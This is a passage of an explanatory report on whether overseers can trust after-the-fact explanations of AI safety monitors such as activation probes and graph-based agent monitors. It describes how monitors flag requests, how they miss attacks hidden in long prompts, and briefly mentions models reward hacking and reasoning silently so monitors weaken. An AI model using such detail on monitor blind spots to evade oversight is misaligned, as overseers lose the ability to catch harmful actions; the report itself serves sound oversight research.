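# Can human overseers trust after-the-fact explanations of AI safety monitors?

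## What safety monitors are and what it means to explain one

A safety monitor is a model that scores another AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states for signs of harm. Companies that run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use monitors because training does not reliably stop a model from helping an attacker or doing something nobody authorised. When a monitor detects trouble, an automated safeguard can respond or a person can review the case, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. A flag is a case that scores above the monitor's threshold and goes to a person. That person, the overseer, decides what to do next, such as blocking a user, halting an agent or closing the case as a false alarm.

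An overseer can learn little from a score alone. Explanation methods try to help by highlighting the words, features or connections that produced the score. Many use mask optimization, a search for a small set of input parts that is enough to keep the score unchanged. Researchers disagree on whether the monitor actually relied on those parts. They have also tested these methods mostly on classifiers of molecules, film reviews and photographs, and rarely on safety monitors, so it is unclear how far each result applies to monitors.

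### How a probe raises a flag

Gemini is Google's family of language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmless request that looks like an attack: "Explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited the Apache Struts vulnerability." This is a history question about a famous data theft.

The language model cuts the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each of its layers, a long list of numbers for each token. That list is the token's activation vector, h. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on these vectors. Its score is

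score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers collect examples labeled "harmful" or "harmless" and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. If w·h is 2.1 for the Equifax request and b is −1.5, the score is σ(0.6), or about 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags the request.

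A prompt has many tokens and therefore many vectors h. The simplest probe averages w·h over all of them, and Kramár and colleagues found that this works badly on long inputs. When they hid attacks in prompts full of computer code, the averaging probe missed 99% of them, presumably because a few suspicious tokens barely change an average over hundreds of thousands. The probe they selected for further study slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt and keeps the highest weighted average it finds, and it missed only 3% of the attacks.

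The choice between averaging and taking a maximum also changes what there is to explain. In an averaging probe, every token position contributes a share of the score that anyone can calculate exactly, while in a windowed probe one short stretch of text determines the score. A probe can still need a separate explanation method, because the language model mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector of each later one. A high value at "vulnerability" may therefore depend a good deal on an earlier "exploited". DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, suggest that this mixing is probably why attention weights (the weights a model uses to combine tokens) make poor explanations. A highlight over the words of the prompt thus explains both the probe and all the layers of the monitored model beneath it.

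Whether a monitor flags a request also depends on its threshold. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and only 2 on false alarms about harmless security questions. They accept some false alarms of that last kind, and their selected probe flagged 6.7% of the harmless security questions in the short-prompt test. The Equifax request therefore reached a human reviewer partly because of a policy about which mistakes to tolerate, and highlighting words in the request will not show that policy.

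A second model may also check a flag before any person sees it. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade that lets prompts with low probe scores through, treats those with high scores as attacks, and sends those in between to an LLM to classify. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the LLM alone, although the error bars are wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same arrangement. Its probes performed about as well as medium-sized LLM monitors with roughly a millionth of the computation, because the monitored model (Llama-3.3-70B in their experiments) has already computed the activations that the probes use. When a cascade sends a prompt to the LLM, an explanation of the probe covers only part of how that prompt was classified.

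### Monitors that work on graphs

Some harms arise from interactions between agents. For example, one agent in a group might receive a planted instruction and repeat it to its neighbours, and after a few rounds of conversation most of the group is working from false information. A graph-based monitor represents agents or tokens as nodes and their interactions as edges. It scores them with a graph neural network, which updates the numbers at each node by combining them with those of the node's neighbours.

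*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for groups of agents that runs at the end of each round of dialogue. A text-embedding model turns everything an agent has said so far into a vector, which serves as that agent's node in a graph. It also turns the messages one agent has sent another into a vector for the edge between them. A graph network then updates each agent's node several times, using information from the agents that send it messages. Finally, the monitor applies a sigmoid to a learned score, just as a probe does, to give the probability that the agent is under attack. If the probability is high, the system deletes the agent's outgoing edges for the next round, so the agent can still receive messages but can't send any.

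Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated groups in which some agents were assigned to be attackers. The monitor lowered the success rate of injected instructions by about 21 and 22 percentage points on two sets of questions, and the success rate of attacks through agents' tools by about 13 points. These results measure detection and repair but don't explain why the monitor picked a given agent. That is hard to see because each update brings in the neighbours' messages, so a high score for one agent may come from its own words or from what another agent told it. To tell which, an overseer will need an explanation that covers edges as well as nodes.

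Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, treat a language model's tokens as nodes in a graph. They draw an edge wherever one token attends to another, attach activations to the nodes, and train a graph network to score single tokens or whole answers for made-up content. Like a probe, this monitor takes internal states as input, but it treats them as a network, as G-Safeguard does with its inputs.

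### What is in use in 2026

The clearest example of a probe in use is at Google, where findings by Kramár and colleagues informed the deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Their experiments cover only prompts and leave probes on the model's answers to later work. In their set-up, a score above the threshold can trigger an automatic mitigation in place of the normal reply. Other probes are still at the research stage. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for example, presents probes that detect in real time when a model is gaming the scoring of its task.

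*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more common kind of monitor is an LLM that reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. OpenAI includes the monitoring of written reasoning among the layers of its safety approach, but warns that it may stop working. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents test results in which several of the properties that monitors depend on are already weakening. According to a Chinese news account of AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test had reached about 6 minutes. As this trend continues, probes matter more, because they take activations as input and so do not depend on the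 model writing down its reasoning. However, an overseer can read written reasoning but not an activation vector, so using probes makes the overseer more dependent on explanation methods.

### Three questions about one flag

For the Equifax request, the overseer sees the prompt, the score of 0.65, and highlights on "exploited" and "vulnerability". The overseer can easily mistake which question the highlights answer.

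Good highlights show what caused the monitor's score. Perhaps the probe responds to vocabulary about break-ins and would give a high score to almost any sentence containing those two words.

Whether Gemini, the monitored model, itself treats the request as an attack and shapes its reply accordingly depends on what its later layers do with the activations. Training a probe shows that the activations contain information that separates harmful from harmless examples, but not that the model uses that information. Goodfire aptly describes an internal signal that "accompanies" cheating, since a signal can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

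The case here is not harmful, so a perfectly accurate account of the monitor's reasons would be an account of a mistake. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) formally distinguishes explaining a classifier from explaining its task. A classifier is explainable when a small part of the input carries nearly all the information about the classifier's output. A task is explainable when a small part of the input carries nearly all the information about the true label. Neither implies the other. The paper's example is a classifier that ignores its input, as a monitor that flags everything would. A complete explanation of that monitor's output contains no words from the input and gives the overseer no information about harm.

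Zheng and colleagues also prove that the gap between explaining the classifier's output and explaining the truth shrinks as the classifier gets more accurate. For a yes-or-no task, and under a technical condition on the explanation, the information about the truth that the explanation leaves out is at most ζ + H(ε). Here ζ is the information it leaves out about the classifier's output, ε is the classifier's error rate, and H(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε). At an error rate of 5%, this bound is about 0.29 bits even when ζ is zero. If one case in a hundred is harmful, the true label carries only about 0.08 bits in total, so the bound guarantees nothing. When harms are this rare, even a good explanation of the monitor can't replace looking at the case itself.

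### Faithfulness and plausibility

A post-hoc explanation of a model's decision is produced by a separate method after the decision is made. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that highlights are usually post-hoc. They appeal to developers, who can add them to a model without altering or retraining it. But because a separate method produces the explanation, it can misstate how the model reached its score.

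Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define the standard terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The judge mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning and acts on it. An overseer deciding whether to ban a user is in much the same position.

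The Equifax flag shows how a plausible explanation can differ from a faithful one. Highlights on "exploited" and "vulnerability" look right because a person would have picked those words too. But suppose that most of the attacks in the probe's training data named a target company, and that the probe had learned to respond to company names. The faithful highlight would then fall on "Equifax". It would look silly, but it would be more useful than the plausible highlights because it would expose a defect that someone can repair.

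DeYoung and colleagues measured a gap of this kind on a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They compared two ways of ranking words: the classifier's own attention weights, and LIME, a method that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. Attention agreed better with the words that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.417 on a measure of ranking quality, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random rankings. But removing LIME's top words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention's top words. The ranking closer to the human annotations therefore picked out words that had less effect on the output. A probe on Gemini could show a similar gap, though its size may differ because such a probe is very different from a film-review classifier.

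Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure faithfulness. They also reject testing whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Researchers now often treat this kind of helpfulness as a separate quality, which Sun calls utility. An overseer who only has to sort good flags from bad might reasonably settle for utility, but it would not help an engineer trying to repair the probe.

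Jacovi and Goldberg also think we should ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

### Measuring faithfulness by keeping and removing

Nobody can look up a monitor's true reasons and compare an explanation with them, so researchers test explanations indirectly, by changing the input and running the model again. An explanation is sufficient if keeping only the highlighted parts leaves the output unchanged, and necessary if removing them changes it. Two research communities measure these two properties with nearly the same pair of numbers, under different names. Here, p(x) is the model's score on the full input x, and e is the highlighted part.

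| Test | Calculation | Graph field | Text field | Good value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | p(x) − p(e) | Fid− | sufficiency | near 0 |
| Remove the explanation | p(x) − p(x without e) | Fid+ | comprehensiveness | high |

The text names come from DeYoung and colleagues, and the graph names from Zheng and colleagues. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph networks, applies the text pair to graphs, which confirms how similar the two pairs are. Confusingly, a low "sufficiency" score means a more sufficient explanation.

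For the Equifax request, suppose the score falls from 0.65 to 0.60 when only "exploited" and "vulnerability" remain, and to 0.20 when only those two words are removed. Then Fid− is 0.05 and Fid+ is 0.45. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) combines them with the formula 2 × Fid+ × (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−), which gives 0.61 here. Some researchers count changed decisions instead of measuring changes in the score. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the version based on probability scores is more sensitive. The difference matters to an overseer because a removal that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.55 has a large effect, yet the request is still flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

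Neither number is enough alone. An explanation that highlights the whole prompt is perfectly sufficient but useless, so researchers also limit its size. Necessity can miss words that the monitor relied on. If "breach" and "exploited" would each have raised the flag without the other, removing either one changes almost nothing, so its Fid+ is near zero. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute this kind of problem to an assumption behind all heat maps, that each part of the input contributes independently. They report the assumption without endorsing it.

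"Removing" a part means replacing it with something else, because a probe needs an activation vector and a graph network needs numbers at every node. The replacement may be a zero, an average, a special blank token, or random values. For example, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) shuffles node features within the same graph and averages over ten shuffles. Using zeros instead could give different scores for the same explanation of the same model.

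### The positions in dispute

Defenders of masks point out that these tests run the monitor itself, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion about what counts as a good reason. If two words alone keep the score at 0.60 and removing them lowers it to 0.20, that shows how this probe behaves, whether or not the words look sensible.

Critics accept the arithmetic but question what it means. Zheng and colleagues point to a standard set of molecules in which the explanation consists of two chemical bonds, far smaller than any molecule the classifier was trained on. The classifier's output on such a fragment may reflect how unusual the input is more than how important the missing parts are. A two-word excerpt from a prompt may be just as unlike the inputs a probe was trained on.

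Some of these critics conclude that the only way to measure the importance of the highlighted parts is to remove them from all the data, train a new model, and see how much accuracy it loses. DeYoung and colleagues reused the existing model instead, and Zheng and colleagues object that an evaluator often cannot retrain the model. A monitor's overseer has another reason to be wary of retraining, since the new model is not the one that raised the flag.

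The remaining position is that monitors should output their reasons together with their scores instead of being explained afterward. One such design is a two-stage model in which the second stage receives only the snippets that the first selects. DeYoung and colleagues regard this design as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg do not take built-in interpretability for granted, and would put a self-explaining monitor through the same tests as a post-hoc method.

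## The case that masks show what the monitor relied on

Suppose a monitor scores the Equifax request at 0.88, and still gives 0.88 when a mask keeps only the word "breach". An overseer who doubts this can blank out the other words and run the monitor once more. The result is a fact about the monitor that raised the flag, because the mask comes from querying that monitor directly, whereas LIME explains the score using a simplified copy.

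*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) builds its method on this idea. The method looks for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of input parts that keeps the model's score above its decision threshold when everything else is masked. Carter and colleagues regard the resulting explanations as faithful to any type of model because they only identify information that is enough for the decision and don't try to describe the computation inside the model. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) compares masking with rival methods. A low attention weight or a small gradient does not guarantee that the model ignores a word, but a word that a mask has fully removed cannot affect the output of the masked run.

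For a linear probe, one can prove that the search finds the right parts. Carter and colleagues show that the first subset it returns consists of the features that contribute most to the score, and never includes a feature that has zero weight or pushes the score down. No such proof is possible for graph networks and language models, and they have far too many subsets to try one by one, so researchers have looked for faster ways to search.

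### How GNNExplainer finds a mask

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, set out a search that several later methods build on. Take a graph-based monitor like G-Safeguard that has flagged one agent in a group. The overseer wants to know which messages (the edges of the graph) account for the flag. GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph G_S that has the highest mutual information with the monitor's output Y:

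MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The monitor is already trained, so H(Y) stays the same whichever subgraph we choose. Maximising the expression therefore means finding the subgraph on which the monitor is least uncertain about its label.

A group with 50 message edges has 2^50 subgraphs, about a million billion. GNNExplainer avoids trying them all by weighting each edge instead of either keeping or removing it. The weight is m = σ(M), where M can be any real number and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. An edge with a weight of 0.3 counts at three-tenths of its normal strength. The monitor's output changes smoothly with the weights, so an optimizer can improve them a little at a time.

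He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give the loss that most implementations minimise:

loss = −ln p(m) + α · (sum of the weights) + β · (average entropy of the weights).

Here p(m) is the probability that the monitor assigns to its original label when it runs on the weighted graph. The first term is small when the monitor still flags the masked graph. The size penalty grows with each edge kept. The entropy penalty for each edge is −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m), which is zero at m = 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5. It discourages half-kept edges, which don't correspond to anything that happened in the group.

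GNNExplainer then runs the search by gradient descent. It starts from some initial weights, calculates how a small change in each one would affect the loss, moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Finally, it discards the edges with low weights. A similar procedure gives a mask over the node features.

Two of these steps involve choices that an overseer might not notice. Ying and colleagues set the size limit, at ten for their real-world graphs, so the length of the explanation partly reflects that choice. They also justify the fractional weights with an inequality that requires the network to be convex. They acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, but report that the search often ends in a local minimum with a good explanation. *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems* (2026) still uses the method, applying it to a network that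 predicts control settings, again with terms that favor small size and weights near 0 or 1.

The first term of the loss also rewards any mask that raises the probability of the flag, even above its original value, so the search can lower the loss by deleting evidence against the flag. He and colleagues demonstrated this with a one-layer network that predicted whether a node in a 2,000-node graph had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer kept the edges that supported the prediction and gave zero weight both to edges that opposed it and to edges from grey nodes, which had no bearing on it. In the Equifax request, the opening "Explain how" might lower the score because it suggests a history question, and a mask would then drop those words just as it drops "the".

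He and colleagues found that running the search again for the opposite label remedies this, because the second mask keeps the opposing evidence. They also found that keeping every edge with a positive gradient reproduced GNNExplainer's masks on this task almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 would mean identical). Their proof requires that an edge push the score in the same direction at every weight between 0 and 1. This held for most edges when their networks classified nodes, but for almost none when the networks classified whole graphs.

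### Training one network to mask many inputs

GNNExplainer learns a new mask from scratch for each flag, which is slow when an overseer has thousands of flags. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proposes PGExplainer, which trains one small network to produce all the masks. For each edge, this network takes the vectors the monitor computed for the two nodes it connects and outputs a number ω. The edge's probability of staying in the explanation is σ(ω).

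Training has to try out graphs with some edges removed, but gradient descent cannot work through a coin toss. PGExplainer uses a smooth substitute. It draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 and gives the edge the weight

σ((ln ε − ln(1 − ε) + ω) / τ).

When the temperature τ is low, this weight is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it is close to 1 with probability σ(ω). For any τ above zero, the weight varies smoothly with ω, so the network can be trained using gradients. The loss is the same as before, summed over many inputs. Once trained, PGExplainer can explain a new input in one pass, and on synthetic graphs and molecules Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

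Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, designed GraphMask for graph networks that process language. They object that GNNExplainer's low weights are not zero. An edge with a weight of 0.05 still passes on a faint message, so nobody can be sure that it had no effect. GraphMask samples its weights from a distribution that produces exact zeros, and puts a learned vector in place of each removed message. (What to substitute for a removed part is a dispute of its own.)

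GraphMask also minimises the number of edges it keeps, on condition that the output stays within a tolerance of the original output. A multiplier λ enforces this condition by increasing the penalty for deviations for as long as the output is outside the tolerance. Because the target is the original output and not the highest possible score, the objective does not reward deleting evidence against a flag.

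Its small network decides separately for each layer whether to keep a message, using only the message and the states of the two nodes at that layer. An important consequence is that it cannot use the final answer to make this decision.

### Masks on words and on activations

De Cao and colleagues apply the same approach to language models in a method called DiffMask. A small classifier at each layer takes the model's hidden states (its activations) up to that layer and marks each token to be kept or removed. If any classifier marks a token for removal, DiffMask replaces it with a learned vector. It then runs the model again and checks that the output has stayed close to the original. A variant masks the hidden states at one layer instead of the input tokens, then recomputes the layers above.

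For a probe, these two versions measure different things, because a mask on words explains the language model beneath the probe as well as the probe itself. De Cao and colleagues show how much the results can differ, using BERT, a language model they had trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. BERT did not need the special input tokens that mark the start and end of a sentence, but the hidden states at those positions were among the most important in the network. The model apparently uses those positions to collect information from the rest of the sentence. If a probe on Gemini behaved similarly, a faithful mask on its activations might highlight a full stop, and the overseer would learn little about which words had mattered.

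BERT also performed as well with the masks as without them. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 37.9% on full reviews and 38.3% after DiffMask had removed 46% of the tokens, which supports the claim that the removed words were dispensable. An overseer can check with one run that a mask is sufficient, but it is harder to check that no smaller mask exists. De Cao and colleagues compared mask optimization with an exhaustive search on single sentences of up to 25 words, using a simpler sentiment classifier, and the optimizer found an optimal mask for only 33% of them.

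### A test with known answers

Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a task in which they knew which edges mattered. Each graph is a star with 6 to 12 coloured edges. A network must predict whether one named colour, x, is more common than another, y. They trained a one-layer graph network that got every example right. To do so, it has to count the edges of both colours, and only those should affect its answer, so a faithful explanation keeps all of them and drops the rest.

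The table gives their results in percent. Precision is the share of highlighted edges that were important, recall is the share of important edges that the method highlighted, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | How it works | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | searches for the smallest sufficient subgraph of each graph | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | optimizes a soft mask for each graph | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
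| GraphMask, separate | optimizes a mask for each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GraphMask, shared | trains one network on many graphs | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Integrated gradients | adds up gradients, without a mask | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| Information bottleneck | adds noise to parts of the input | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |

GNNExplainer never highlighted a wrong edge, but it missed five out of every six that the network had used. This is because the smallest subgraph that preserves the network's answer leaves out edges that the network used. If a graph has four x edges and two y edges, a single x edge is enough to preserve the answer that x is more common. If x is not more common, an empty graph preserves the answer too. A better optimizer would not help, because erasure search does no better.

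Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias. A search that is given the final answer can find a shortcut to it that the network never used. The shared version of GraphMask must choose which edges to keep without being given which colour has more edges, and it must use the same rule for every graph. The rule that works is to keep the edges of both colours named in the question.

This supports masks in general but counts against the most common way of making them. GNNExplainer's masks were accurate but incomplete. An overseer would want to know that the network was counting, and a mask that shows one edge doesn't reveal that. A mask could mislead in the same way about a monitor that weighs suspicious messages against harmless ones.

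The same pattern appeared in a larger model that answers questions by linking mentions of people and places across documents. GNNExplainer assigned only 4.3% of its importance to edges in the bottom layer. But when Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed that layer's edges from every example, accuracy fell by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. Most of the edges that the shared version of GraphMask kept were in the bottom layer. It kept 27% of all edges, which reduced accuracy by 0.4%, and five training runs with different random seeds produced fairly similar selections. Neither this model nor the star-graph network is a safety monitor, but both are graph networks of the general type that G-Safeguard uses.

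### Two cues that are each enough

A mask can also leave out an entire second reason. Let x₁ be 1 if the request contains "breach" and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ do the same for "exploited". Suppose that the monitor's score is

p = σ(−2 + 4 · max(x₁, x₂)).

Both words are present, so the logit (the number inside the sigmoid) is 2 and p is 0.88. Keeping either word alone leaves p at 0.88. Removing one changes nothing, and removing both lowers p to 0.12. Now let the optimizer minimise −ln p + 0.1 · (mask size):

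| Mask keeps | p | −ln p | Size penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0.12 | 2.127 | 0 | 2.127 |
| "breach" | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.1 | 0.227 |
| "exploited" | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.1 | 0.227 |
| both words | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.2 | 0.327 |

The two one-word masks tie for the lowest loss, and the complete answer has a higher loss than either. Which word the optimizer selects depends on the initial weights. Suppose they are 0.6 for "breach" and 0.5 for "exploited". Only the larger weight affects the maximum, so gradient descent raises it to lower the first term of the loss. The smaller weight only adds to the size penalty, so gradient descent lowers it. After one step of size 0.1, the weights are about 0.75 and 0.49, and the gap keeps growing until the mask contains only "breach". Swapping the initial weights produces a mask that contains only "exploited".

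Taking the maximum is a realistic choice, since the windowed probe that Kramár and colleagues selected also does this. If a long prompt has two suspicious passages far apart, either one may be enough to trigger a flag.

A one-word mask shows that "breach" alone is enough for this monitor to flag the request, because it still gives 0.88 with the other words blanked out. An overseer could easily draw the false conclusion that the monitor would have let the request through without "breach". An engineer who retrained the monitor to ignore that word would still get the same false alarm. If two overseers ran the search from different starting points, they might argue about which word was responsible, or decide that the monitor was erratic, even though it had behaved identically both times.

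The mistake could do more harm in a group of agents. Suppose three neighbours have sent an agent the same planted instruction, and any one of their messages would keep the agent's score high. If the mask picks out only one neighbour and the overseer cuts that connection, the other two will continue to pass on the instruction.

Sharing one masking network across many inputs helps here only under certain conditions. Suppose each gate takes only its own word as input, and the training data contain equal numbers of requests with "breach" alone, "exploited" alone and both. Always keeping both words gives an average loss of 0.26. Always dropping "exploited" gives 0.86, because it removes the only cue from some requests. The network therefore learns to keep both. But if the two words always occur together in the training data, dropping one gives a lower loss (0.227) than keeping both (0.327). The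 masks would then be consistent across requests, but they would always omit the same reason.

### How often there is more than one reason

In *Zorro*, Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) looked for multiple explanations of the same prediction in graph networks that classify scientific papers by their citations. They counted a set of nodes and features as an explanation if the prediction stayed the same at least 85% of the time when they randomized everything else. They then searched for more explanations that did not overlap with the first. About half of the 300 papers they studied had 2 to 10 separate explanations, and this happened with every type of network they tried. They expect many more if explanations are allowed to overlap.

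*Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching* (2023) likewise reports that graph networks can reach a correct prediction from several different subgraphs of the same size, so a strict size limit does not single out one answer. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that even for some decision trees, which are very simple models, the number of minimal sufficient reasons for one input grows exponentially. By its formula, a tree with 101 yes-or-no features and 203 nodes can have 1,024 such reasons for a single decision.

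These results make it unlikely that safety monitors typically have only one reason for each flag, though nobody seems to have counted the reasons. Developers may even want this redundancy, so that an attacker can't escape detection by removing one suspicious word.

### Asking for more than the smallest mask

One response is to change the objective. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) requires an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) maximises a lower bound on the probability that an explanation is both. The bound is the probability that the label changes without the explanation, plus the probability that it stays the same with it, minus 1. If "without" means deleting the highlighted words, one cue scores 0.12 + 0.88 − 1 = 0 and both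 cues together score 0.88 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.76, so the optimiser now selects both words.

That mask is also ambiguous, because a monitor that needs both words at once would get the same one. Shapley values don't remove the ambiguity. They divide the score among the words by averaging what each word adds over every order of adding them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a review in which "good" and "refreshing" receive equal importance, which alone does not show how the two words work together. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) concludes that a prediction can have more than one correct explanation, and that Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets are designed to find different ones.

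Carter and colleagues deal with the problem by continuing to search. Their algorithm removes words one at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal lowers the score least, and then rebuilds a sufficient subset from the last words it removed. It masks that subset and repeats until the remaining words no longer support the decision. They prove that the algorithm finds every pattern if a model takes the maximum of several separate patterns, each just enough for the decision. The table compares these approaches on three monitors. Each monitor has a logit of 2 with the cues it needs and −2 without them.

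| Approach | Either word is enough | Both words are needed | Only "breach" counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient mask | "breach" or "exploited", depending on the start | both | "breach" |
| Necessary and sufficient mask | both | both | "breach" |
| Shapley values | 0.38 each | 0.38 each | 0.76 and 0 |
| Repeated search | "breach"; "exploited" | "breach" with "exploited" | "breach" |

Only the repeated search always gives a different result for each monitor, but it takes many runs on long prompts. Finding the first subset takes 66 runs for the 11-word Equifax request and about 50 million for a 10,000-word prompt. If the search masks words, every run includes the language model. The search also finds only subsets that share no words. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* describes a review in which "Tastes good" and "Tastes refreshing" are each sufficient. Once the search finds one of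 these phrases, it masks that phrase, including "Tastes", so it never finds the other.

For a long prompt, an overseer can get much of the benefit by running the monitor once more with only the highlighted words removed. If the score is 0.88 with "breach" alone and still 0.88 without it, the remaining words contain at least one other sufficient reason for the score, and the overseer knows to look for it.

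## The objection that masked inputs are unlike anything the monitor has seen

Producing or checking any mask in the previous section involves running the monitor on an input with gaps. Users do not send such inputs, and a monitor's training data rarely contain them. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's output on such an input depends partly on incidental details of how developers built and initialised the model. People then misread an explanation that relies on this output.

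Their example is a version of BERT that learns from a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To explain the label for "delightful", we replace the word with BERT's mask token, a special symbol for a missing word, and see how far the model's confidence falls. Because each input is a single word, every explanation uses the same baseline, the model's output for a lone mask token. The dictionary contains no mask tokens, so the model couldn't learn from it what to output for one. That output depends mostly on the model's design, its training settings and its random starting weights.

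Suppose developers train this classifier twice from different starting weights, and both copies give "delightful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. For the mask token, one copy outputs 0.90 and the other 0.20. The importance of "delightful" is then 0.05 in the first copy and 0.75 in the second, although both copies learned the same thing about the word.

Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. People expect highlights to show what the model learned to treat as evidence, and don't expect the highlights to depend on a random seed. The same argument applies to fidelity scores, which also depend on the model's outputs for masked inputs.

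When a probe monitors a language model, masking can give both of them unfamiliar inputs. If a mask keeps only "breach" in the Equifax request, the language model processes ten blanks and one word, and the probe scores the unusual activations that result. Hase and colleagues tested complete text classifiers, so their numbers don't measure either effect for a probe.

### What to put in the gap

Some replacements disturb a model less than others. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models and ten RoBERTa models (a close relative of BERT) on each of two tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy with each replacement method. The same tokens were removed for every method, so a difference in accuracy between methods comes from the replacement and not from the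 missing information.

Inserting the mask token and blocking the model's attention to the removed positions worked best. Replacing tokens with a vector of zeros was up to 10.5 points less accurate than using the mask token. For RoBERTa on film reviews, cutting words out and closing the gap was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method.

A fifth method fills each gap with words to which another language model assigns high probability, and combines the predictions. Although the result looks like ordinary text, this method was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best one. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, because Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random masks per input for the other four methods but used only one for this method, which was much slower.

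The good result for the mask token may not carry over to the models that companies monitor. BERT learned language by filling in masked words, so it had processed the mask token many times before being trained to classify. Most chatbots learned by predicting the next token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still treats a mask token as a clean replacement for input tokens in LLMs, while warning that replacing them with zeros or averages can add artificial signals. Treating a mask token this way is safer for a model like Steerling-8B, which learned to restore masked tokens during training (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). For this model, a mask token is a normal input that means "no information at this position".

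Developers can check how much blanks disturb their own monitor. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a measure called missingness bias, which is how far the overall distribution of predictions shifts when features are removed at random from many inputs. If a probe flags 1% of harmless prompts, but 30% of the same prompts with random words blanked out, the blanks themselves are raising the scores. Highlights from that probe would need to be recomputed with something other than blanks before anyone relied on them.

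### Training the model on inputs with gaps

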